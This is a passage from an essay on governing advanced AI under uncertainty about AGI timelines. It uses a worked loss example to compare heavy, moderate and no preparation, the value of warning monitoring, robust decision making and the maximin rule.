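*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends this approach for governing the most advanced AI. Under deep uncertainty, it argues, policies can fail because the parties can't agree on assumptions and do nothing, or because they agree on one future and have no plan for any other. Most current work on AI governance tries to prevent harm, for example through testing and limits on use. Few proposals address how companies and governments should coordinate in a crisis. A company's safety policy can control what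 that company releases, but it does little to help everyone else adapt when something unexpected happens.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly recommends investments that are useful whether AGI comes early or late, such as standards for evaluating AI, monitoring and safety research. It treats the recent move towards earlier forecasts as a real signal because several methods that it considers independent show the same move. Their independence is doubtful, but the investments would be worth making even if the methods are not independent. The report also warns that if the earliest forecasts are right, many of these preparations may not be ready in time.

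The same problem affects plans to start small and do more when there are warning signs. Suppose the government prepares moderately but also pays 2 for monitoring, so that its loss is 12 if AGI comes late. If AGI comes soon and the warning arrives in time, the government strengthens its preparations and loses 35. Without a timely warning, it loses 47. If w is the chance of getting the warning in time when AGI comes soon, this plan has a lower expected loss than ordinary moderate preparation when

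w > 1 / (6p)

If the chance of AGI coming soon is 40%, monitoring is worth the money when the warning is at least 42% likely to arrive in time. If the chance is 20%, the warning must be at least 83% likely to arrive in time. The disagreement between 20% and 50% made no difference to the choice of moderate preparation, but it can affect whether the government should add monitoring.

Critics can object that robust decision making still relies on judgement, just at a different step. An analyst who runs the original example with every value of p from 0 to 100% will find that heavy preparation is best in 43% of the runs, moderate preparation in 42% and no preparation in 15%. If she stops at 70% because she thinks nobody sensible would go higher, moderate preparation is best in 60% of the runs and heavy in only 18%. Counting runs is therefore a poor way to choose a plan, for the same reason that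 counting scenarios was a poor way to estimate risk. Finding out where a plan fails is more useful, and people who reject the analyst's numbers can replace them and run the test again.

Someone still has to list the possible situations. Suppose a critic points out that heavy preparation might alarm rival countries and start a race. The government adds a third case, in which heavy preparation loses 120, moderate 60 and none 100. Maximin now favours moderate preparation, because its worst loss is 60, and a government that had used the rule to justify heavy preparation would have to change its plan. Running a million more scenarios with the original two cases would not have revealed the risk of a race.
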